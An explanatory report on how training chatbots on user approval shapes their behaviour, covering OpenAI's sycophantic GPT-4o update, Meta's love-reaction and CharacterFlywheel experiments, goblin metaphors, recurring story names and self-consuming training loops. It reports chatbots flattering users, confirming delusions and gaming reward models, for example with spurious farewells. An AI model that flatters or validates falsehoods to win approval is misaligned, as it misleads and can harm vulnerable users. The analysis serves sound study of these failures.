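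In Olmo 3, one of these models, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training, a much smaller increase than Blank and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues pressed the model with up to four increasingly forceful objections, which may have made the rate high even before preference training and left it less room to rise. Many of Olmo 3's preference labels also depended only on which model wrote the reply, so this result is weak evidence of how training on users' thumbs-ups would affect a model.

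*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that real users had on Anthropic's Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. An automated classifier identified conversations in which the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential to distort beliefs, such as by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sycophantic validation was the most common way this happened. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

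Users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. This is consistent with some people rewarding harmful validation, but the comparison isn't randomised. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software, and people may click thumbs-up more often after a personal conversation than after a coding problem. Vulnerable users also don't necessarily reward bad advice. A fairer test would compare ratings of validating and corrective replies to similar users on the same subject.

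## Deployed chatbots trained on user reactions

Training on real users' approval has already changed chatbots that millions of people use. OpenAI has explained how an April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic, and Meta has published two papers on training chatbots to get more reactions and longer conversations. All three accounts come from companies describing their own products, and just one compares models that differ only in the weight given to users' reactions.

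### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24–25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

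OpenAI trains these updates with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which combines several reward signals with different weights. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

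Adding a reward can have this effect even if nobody changes the old one. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply half a point below a candid one, the thumbs reward scores it two points above, and the total is a weighted average of the two. With a 10% weight on the thumbs reward, the flattering reply's total is 0.25 points lower than the candid one's. With a 25% weight, it is 0.125 points higher. If the base model flatters 40% of the time and the optimisation pressure is 5, the exponential formula gives a flattery rate of 16% in the first case and 55% in the second. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

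### Why testing did not stop the release

The new version did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, including those for behaviour. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI already had guidelines against it. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions and used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them to a handful for A/B testing. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. This procedure resembles best-of-N sampling, but it chooses among whole models instead of replies. If the candidates differ in how much they flatter people, and flattery brings people back, picking the winner selects for flattery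 even if no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are used in training.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway because its metrics were positive, and now says the release was a mistake.

Users began complaining immediately. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Neither the people who complained publicly nor the people who click thumbs-up are a random sample of users. But the people who complained objected to something the A/B test could not measure, since it tracked ratings, preferences and usage.

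### How well the evidence supports OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI inferred that the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and added fresher training data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A week after the release, OpenAI published what it called an early assessment, saying that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and compare the two models, and it described no such test in its explanation.

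Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, in which the company's teams examined what went into HH and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This supports the company's account but isn't independent evidence, because it describes the company's own investigation.

The thumbs reward may not explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If the reward was first used in training in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI account, describes thumbs data as part of how the company normally shapes its models, so outsiders can't tell whether the March version had also learned from such data in some other way.

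The episode is better evidence about testing than about training. OpenAI's experts noticed the problem before release, but users in the A/B test preferred the sycophantic version. Their preference is consistent with the Stanford experiments, in which people rated advice higher when it affirmed them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to experts' impressions and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. OpenAI did not commit in either account to removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the reward.

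For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed, but it covers more than agreement with false beliefs. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

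The card doesn't state whether testing and training used different scoring methods. If the methods were similar, GPT-5 may have learned to satisfy the scorer in ways that overstate the improvement. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figures can't show how much of the drop came from the new reward.

Some users objected to losing GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who credited its warmth with helping them through anxiety and depression. Altman soon said GPT-4o would return. In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%.

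OpenAI continued to learn from users in other ways. GPT-5 included a router that decided which model should answer each message, and OpenAI trained it partly on users' preferences and on when they switched models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of factual errors in cases that users had flagged. This test uses complaints without rewarding a model for being liked.

### Meta's training on "love" reactions

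*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cleaner experiment. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. The reactions cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation on a warm note.

The team chose this signal partly because it predicted whether new users would stay. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that a user loved on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These figures adjust for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but they are still correlations. People who already enjoy a chatbot may be more likely both to react and to return.

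Han and colleagues trained the reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on a million examples, upsampling replies that received a love reaction to 10% of the total. Each example included up to ten turns of conversation, and the model was trained to predict a label of 1 for a love reaction or 0 for none. Replies that users liked but didn't react to therefore counted as negative examples, an extreme case of the non-response problem.

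By the formula for upsampling, raising the share of loved replies from 0.1% to 10% means drawing each loved reply about 111 times as often as each of the others. The main benefit is efficiency, since a million evenly drawn replies would include only about 1,000 love reactions. The upsampling shouldn't change which replies a capable reward model prefers, because it multiplies the odds of a love reaction by 111 for every reply. Two replies that users would love 0.1% and 0.2% of the time would get predictions of about 10% and 18%, in the same order.

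The upsampling also shifts the mix of conversations less than one might expect from the factor of 111. If companionship made up 10% of all messages but half of the loved messages, it would make up about 14% of the reward model's training data. Users' choices about when to react probably matter more than the upsampling, because they determine what the label means.

The reward model gave a loved reply a higher score than an unloved one 85% of the time. It could have achieved some of this by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. A second test is more convincing because ten earlier versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, so differences in their average scores must have come from their replies. Those averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions in A/B tests.

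### What more weight on love did

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama with rewards for helpfulness, safety and love. The versions differed only in the weight on love. Each reward had its own set of prompts. At each step, the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one that scored highest.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
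| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in love reactions | none | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The changes in love reactions come from an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. They are small in absolute terms. For every million replies, the baseline would get about 1,000 love reactions, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280.

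The 28% increase is well beyond chance, with a 95% interval from 19% to 37%. The evidence for the moderate version is weaker, because its interval runs from 0.7% to 19%. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but they had assigned whole users to each version, and one user can send many prompts. The true intervals are probably wider, so the moderate version's gain could be noise.

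Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward score's zero point is arbitrary, so the gap in points is more informative. In the usual reward model, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would choose the baseline's reply over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. These figures are predictions from the helpfulness reward model, as the team didn't report asking annotators to compare the versions directly.

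The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where they were already most common. The team didn't test whether the models agreed more with false beliefs, but they noticed that the love reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the reward model's training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

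### How "bye" spread from the data to users

Farewells became more common because people often gave a love reaction (a heart) at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot was also likely to be saying goodbye. In the reward model's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get this reaction. The reward model then gave farewells high scores, and reinforcement learning made the chatbot say goodbye more often as the weight on love reactions increased.

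The habit of saying goodbye reached real users in the A/B test. In one sample conversation, the moderate version said goodbye to a user who had only greeted it. The aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly to a user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Saying goodbye probably caused few of the love reactions that led the reward model to score it highly. Even if it did cause them, the extra farewells would explain little of the aggressive version's gain. Raising the share of "bye" replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total love reactions if each of those replies were twice as likely as average to get one. The more cheerful tone is a more likely cause of the rest of the increase.

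The way the data was collected made this mistake easier to make. In ordinary preference data, people compare two replies to the same prompt, so a happy ending to the conversation can't explain their preference. Love reactions come from different conversations, so the reward model has to separate the effect of the reply from the effect of the situation. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by breaking up the pairs in a public dataset. Accuracy in predicting people's preferences fell by only 3%. But their test used randomly chosen replies that paid workers had already labelled, so it didn't reproduce users' habit of reacting at the end of a conversation.

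The researchers suggest rewarding a reply for love reactions only when it also scores highly for helpfulness, which should let the chatbot say "bye" when a conversation is naturally ending but not in reply to a greeting. They consider the moderate version a healthy balance, but they don't report whether Meta released either version to all users.

Of the three, this experiment gives the best evidence about cause, because the versions were trained identically except for the weight on love. Raising that weight in steps increased love reactions and farewells and reduced helpfulness. The main weaknesses are that the team used only three weights and describes only one trained model for each.

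### CharacterFlywheel and engagement

Meta's second project openly aimed to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team gathered new conversations, trained new reward models and used them to train the next version, starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Meta released the last eight versions to the public between August 2024 and March 2025.

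The team measured engagement in two ways during week-long A/B tests. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engaged with the product at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. The table shows how each measure changed from the previous version, and how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's on prompts from real users.

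| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Six of the eight versions improved on both measures, and in four of them (10, 11, 13 and 14) both gains were statistically significant. Nie and colleagues summarise this as seven of eight versions improving engagement. Seven did improve on each measure, but they weren't the same seven.

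The A/B tests measured the overall effect of each release, but most releases combined several changes. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test, about as much as the whole release did. Version 10 let characters send images without being asked, and the team considers this the main reason for that version's gain. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the choice of training conversations affected engagement.

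### Limits on over-representation

The team used far more deliberate sampling than a plain draw from the conversation log. After removing unsafe and private material, they grouped prompts by meaning and dropped near-duplicates. They then applied these limits:

- No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it was.
- At least 10% of the samples had to be the first turn of a conversation.
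- Stratified sampling, which draws a set share from each group, kept the mix of languages, regions, uses and conversation lengths close to real traffic or to a chosen target.

The cap on each character's share of the data can greatly reduce the weight of a popular character's conversations. If one character attracted 20% of all conversations, reducing its share to 3% would mean sampling each of its conversations about an eighth as often as each of the others. The published list of key limits doesn't include a cap per user, so a few people who talk to many characters could still have a lot of influence.

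Another sampling rule produced an imbalance by accident. For reinforcement learning, the team wanted prompts that the current model handled badly, and used the common method of choosing those whose replies got low average scores. But the reward model gave long conversations lower scores regardless of quality, so this method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four. The team switched to prompts whose replies received widely varying scores, since the variation suggests that the model could do better.

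One A/B test isolated the effect of sampling by comparing two copies of the same model, one trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from older versions. Using recent prompts raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%. This is good evidence that the choice of training prompts can change how people respond to a deployed chatbot, even when developers don't weight the replies directly.

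### Why Meta kept user signals secondary

CharacterFlywheel's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. The researchers also built models to predict five user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used only the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning.

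Nie and colleagues give several reasons for not using these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give the final answer a thumbs-up, so the predictor learns to favour long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. The same bias produced "bye" in Meta's other experiment, and Nie and colleagues link it to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

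The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore score well by identifying the type of use, without evaluating the reply. It can also rely too much on how happy the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

User signals can influence a model even when they play a small role in training. Meta's annotators chose replies for engagement, and the team used A/B tests of engagement to help decide which changes to keep. As with HH, users' behaviour can shape a model by guiding developers' choice between versions, as well as by supplying rewards.

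### A failed version and other side effects

Version 12 was the clearest failure. Its depth fell by 2.9%, although the reward model trained on user traffic preferred its replies 70.7% of the time. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred them only 43.7% of the time. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model, and decided to keep such preference rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

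The evidence for that limit is thin. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and had some of the largest gains in engagement. Nie and colleagues nevertheless write that versions 13 to 15 all respected the limit. A more convincing warning sign is disagreement between the two reward models, which both rated versions 11 and 14 favourably but whose ratings differed sharply for version 12.

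Side effects also appeared in ordinary replies. The model overused "OMG" (4.14% of replies) and "mind blown" (3.2%), and sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. It also answered some Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. Extra training data reduced the rate of this failure from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult cases.

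Emojis proved harder to control. The researchers hid them from the reward model so it couldn't reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the conversation history, since a model tends to copy the style of earlier turns. Correcting a biased reward may therefore not remove a habit that is already common in the prompts.

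Version 14 also scored lower than Meta's general-purpose Llama of the same size on a test of basic programming (55.8% compared with 86.0%), though it did slightly better on general knowledge. The published measures include tone, refusals and obedience to a character's instructions, but not agreement with users' false beliefs or how users fared over time. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot became better for its users as engagement rose.

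### The case for and against learning from users

Developers argue that paid annotators are a poor substitute for the people a chatbot serves. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of everyday users. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Real conversations also expose failures that developers might not think to test for, such as those in CharacterFlywheel's replies to Hindi speakers.

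Automated judges can't fully replace this information. In a test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a language model picked the corrected revision of a reply 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. A model is therefore a less reliable judge of the errors it can't fix by itself, and those are the errors where users' help is most valuable.

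Critics object mainly to what companies reward. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI optimised for immediate gratification despite potentially harmful outcomes. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but not how often ChatGPT caused it or how much of it came from training on user feedback.

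Measuring engagement over a longer period may not answer the critics. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may simply use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused harm. But given this link, a rise in CharacterFlywheel's depth measure, or in the daily return rate that favoured HH, could reflect dependence as well as usefulness.

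The commercial incentive remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Both sides could accept using complaints to find errors, since that doesn't require rewarding a model for popularity. They disagree more about whether to use approval as a training reward.

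Using reactions more selectively could meet some of the objections. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model first decides whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort. If it is, the model scores the assistant's attempt from 0 for wrong to 100 for exactly right. This filter could discard many of the warm farewells that misled Meta's reward model, but it would still accept clear praise from a user who believes a flattering falsehood.

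## How rare patterns come to dominate a model's output

A habit can become common in a model's output even if very few of the model's training examples contain it. In 2026, researchers traced two such habits back through the training data. One was ChatGPT's frequent use of metaphors about goblins, and the other was a lighthouse keeper named Elias who appears in stories by models from several companies. Researchers found a likely cause for the goblin metaphors, but mostly just ruled out possible causes for the lighthouse keeper.

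### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A larger rise came with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found the mentions clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy supplied 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

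The instructions for Nerdy called for playful language, which explains part of this. To look for other causes, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare replies that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the replies were to the same task, the difference can't be due to some tasks both prompting mentions of goblins and earning high scores. The comparison doesn't show that the word itself earned the reward, since replies that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" through a similar association.

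OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins without the instructions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with them. We would expect this if training had raised the word's score by a similar amount in every context, since that multiplies its odds by the same factor everywhere. By contrast, the simulated therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues gave harmful advice to only a few users, but its other users rewarded the opposite behaviour. OpenAI describes no reward against mentioning goblins outside Nerdy, so training may have done little to teach its model the distinction.

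OpenAI's explanation for how the habit then grew is a loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies contain a creature. Creatures therefore become more common in the model's outputs, some of which OpenAI reuses for supervised fine-tuning, and this makes the model more likely still to mention them. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and the investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

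GPT-5.5 never included the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Training on reused outputs could have passed the habit on, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may also have learned the habit directly from the faulty reward. OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the reused examples, which would separate these two explanations. The evidence that the reward favoured mentions of creatures is therefore stronger than the evidence that reused outputs carried the habit forward.

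OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the version in Codex. Mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after Nerdy's retirement, but the drop is weak evidence about training, because Nerdy had produced two thirds of them.

### Elias and the lighthouse

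Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five differently worded requests for a story, such as "Write a story", and repeated each request 1,000 times per model. The models were small ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plus the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse" and 26.5% had a character called Elias.

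To trace the habit, Hamilton and Mimno had a language model extract the names, places and professions from every story, and kept the words that at least half the models used. They then used a statistical procedure to pick out 11 core words, including Elias, Mara, Elara, "lighthouse", "keeper" and "clockmaker". At least one of these appeared in 88.3% of the stories. They then looked for the same words in 2,700 recent novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public. The table gives uses per million words.

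| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or on the web, so post-training is the most likely source. Yet only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. Going from 4% to 88% multiplies the odds by about 190. By the exponential formula, a reward lead of slightly over one point would be enough for that increase at an optimisation pressure of 5.

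We can't tell from Hamilton and Mimno's counts whether the preference data provided such a lead. Core words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for direct preference optimisation and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. For the preference pairs, however, they counted only the preferred replies. If the rejected replies mention Elias just as often, the pairs do not directly train the model to favour him.

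The low overall share may also be misleading. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about characters the user asked for, so a model learns little from them about what to write when the user makes an open request. For the prompt "Write a story", the more relevant figure is the share of lighthouse stories among replies to similarly open requests, which could be well above 4%. Hamilton and Mimno also suggest, but leave for future work, that later training may teach the model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Much of the fan fiction involves one or the other, so the harmless lighthouse stories would be among the few left.

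In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much Olmo 3's replies varied in meaning across 16 answers to the same prompt. Averaged over 15 tasks, the reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% in preference optimisation. The version that answers without reasoning lost 38% and then 23%. Its fine-tuning data came from more sources, whereas the reasoning version had learned from the outputs of just two other models. So for the version that Hamilton and Mimno used, most of the narrowing happened before any preference training. Elias may have become common at that stage too. This is easy to check, because the model from each stage is public and anyone could ask each one for stories and count how often the name appears.

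Banning a model's favourite character names doesn't stop it from repeating names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name. With ordinary prompts, that chance averaged 7.3%. When the known favourites were banned, the models settled on new ones, many of them invented. A ban shifts probability to the remaining names, which can make matches more likely. For example, if a model uses three names 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, two characters share a name 38% of the time. Banning the first name raises the other two to 60% and 40%, and the chance of a match to 52%. In the study, the chance of a match fell to 0.4% when the model proposed several sets of names and a program chose among them, penalising names it had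 already used often.

### Retraining on selected outputs

OpenAI's loop feeds one model's outputs into the training of the next. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where a loop like this ends. In each round, the model generates K candidates, a person picks one, and the next model learns to reproduce the picks. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. When K is large, the share of output x goes from p_t(x) in round t to

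p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / Z_t

where Z_t is the average of e^r over the current model's outputs. This is the exponential weight from preference training again, with an optimisation pressure of 1. Since the weights multiply, t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as a single round of preference training with a pressure of t.

In the earlier example, reply A has a share of 0.6 and a weight of 1, and reply B has a share of 0.4 and a weight of 3. The weights here are values of e^r, so B's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. One round of reward weighting raises B's share to 67%, which is odds of 2 to 1. Each further round triples those odds, to 6 to 1 and then 18 to 1, so B's share reaches 86% after the second round and 95% after the third. If people choose between only two candidates, B's share grows more slowly, to 52%, 64% and 76% over the three rounds, because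 the two candidates are often the same reply.

A low starting share only delays the outcome. If B starts at 0.1% instead of 40%, it still passes 50% in the seventh round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any number of candidates K ≥ 2, the loop converges to the original model's distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. All other outputs disappear, including ones that people liked almost as much. The speed depends on how much the rewards vary. In each round, the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises by at least (K − 1)/K times its variance, divided by its highest possible value. They assume that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly and that the original model gives the highest-reward outputs a nonzero probability.

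They also ran the loop on a model that generates small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, no class was meant to have an advantage, but the output still became steadily more uneven across classes because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Goblins may have had the same kind of accidental advantage under a reward for playfulness.

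### How original data slows the loop

Real training sets mix a model's outputs with other text. Suppose a fraction s of each round's data is selected outputs and the rest comes from the original distribution. When s is one half, B in the main example no longer takes over, but settles at 61%, up from its original 40%.

The mixture matters even more for a rare reply, because a modest change in how much of the model's output a developer reuses can determine whether the reply stays rare or becomes common. While B is rare, each round multiplies its share by about 3s and adds a small amount from the original data. If s is one half, this factor is 1.5, and a reply that began at 0.1% grows until it makes up 25% of the output. If s is one quarter, the factor is 0.75, and the same reply levels off at 0.3%.

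Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for such mixtures in general, the average of e^r always stays above its original level, so original data weaken the effect of selection without cancelling it. They also prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the original distribution if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the data, which is a quarter with four candidates. In the picture experiment, selected outputs made up a third of the data, and the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose.

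Keeping the original data may not be enough to prevent collapse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider an organisation such as a hospital that generates synthetic records and keeps the ones that most resemble its own small, unrepresentative sample. It adds these to its training set and never removes any records. Earlier work had shown that this prevents collapse when there is no selection step, but Qiao and colleagues prove that with selection the variety of the data still shrinks towards zero, though slowly. Unlike in the previous result, the original records become an ever smaller part of the pool. If every round adds as many records as there were at the start, the originals make up a tenth of the pool after nine rounds. The proof assumes normally distributed data, but the dilution doesn't depend on that.

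### Hostile pickers and changing tastes

So far, everyone has picked according to the same fixed reward. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) let some of the pickers be hostile, for example because a rival company has hired them. They show that if the honest and hostile values of e^r have positive covariance, the honest users' average still rises towards its maximum. If the covariance is negative, this rise is no longer guaranteed, and mixing in real data doesn't by itself restore the guarantee.

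The attack can fail even when the guarantee is lost. If hostile pickers favour A over B by 3 to 1, the reverse of the honest preference, and there are many candidates and no original data, B still takes over completely as long as no more than a quarter of the pickers are hostile. If 40% are hostile, B settles at 70%. The loop tends to exaggerate a majority preference, which does damage in other cases but here protects the majority from a small hostile group.

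Tastes can also change in response to what the model produces. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' preferences shift slightly in each round towards the model's average output. If training uses only selected outputs, any output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' tastes can become the only one left, which the researchers call "winner lock-in". Users then prefer that output, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem. If each round includes enough original data, the system instead reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point. The shift in preferences is an assumption, although Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which AI writing assistants changed people's opinions.

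### A preference for familiar text

Narrow output doesn't require a loop. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame typicality bias, which is people's tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_base(y | x)

where r_true is the reply's real quality, and the base model's probability stands in for familiarity. Putting this into the exponential formula gives

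π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^{1 + αβ} · e^{β · r_true(x, y)}

where β is again the optimisation pressure. Among equally good replies, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, which leaves the base model's probabilities raised to a power above 1. If αβ is 1, the power is 2, and two equally good replies with shares of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. This happens in a single round of training, even if the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly.

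To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies with the same correctness rating from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. People still rated the more probable reply as more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but its size is harder to interpret. The estimates use log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 200 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of only about 0.003. Familiar replies may also be clearer, in which case they really would be more helpful.

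Typicality bias also doesn't easily explain why models use names like Elias and Elara so often. It amplifies whatever the base model already favours, so it should produce stories about people with common names. "Elara" appears only about once in a million words of pretraining fiction. Typicality bias might explain why models' stories are so alike, but some other part of the training must explain why they share these particular names.

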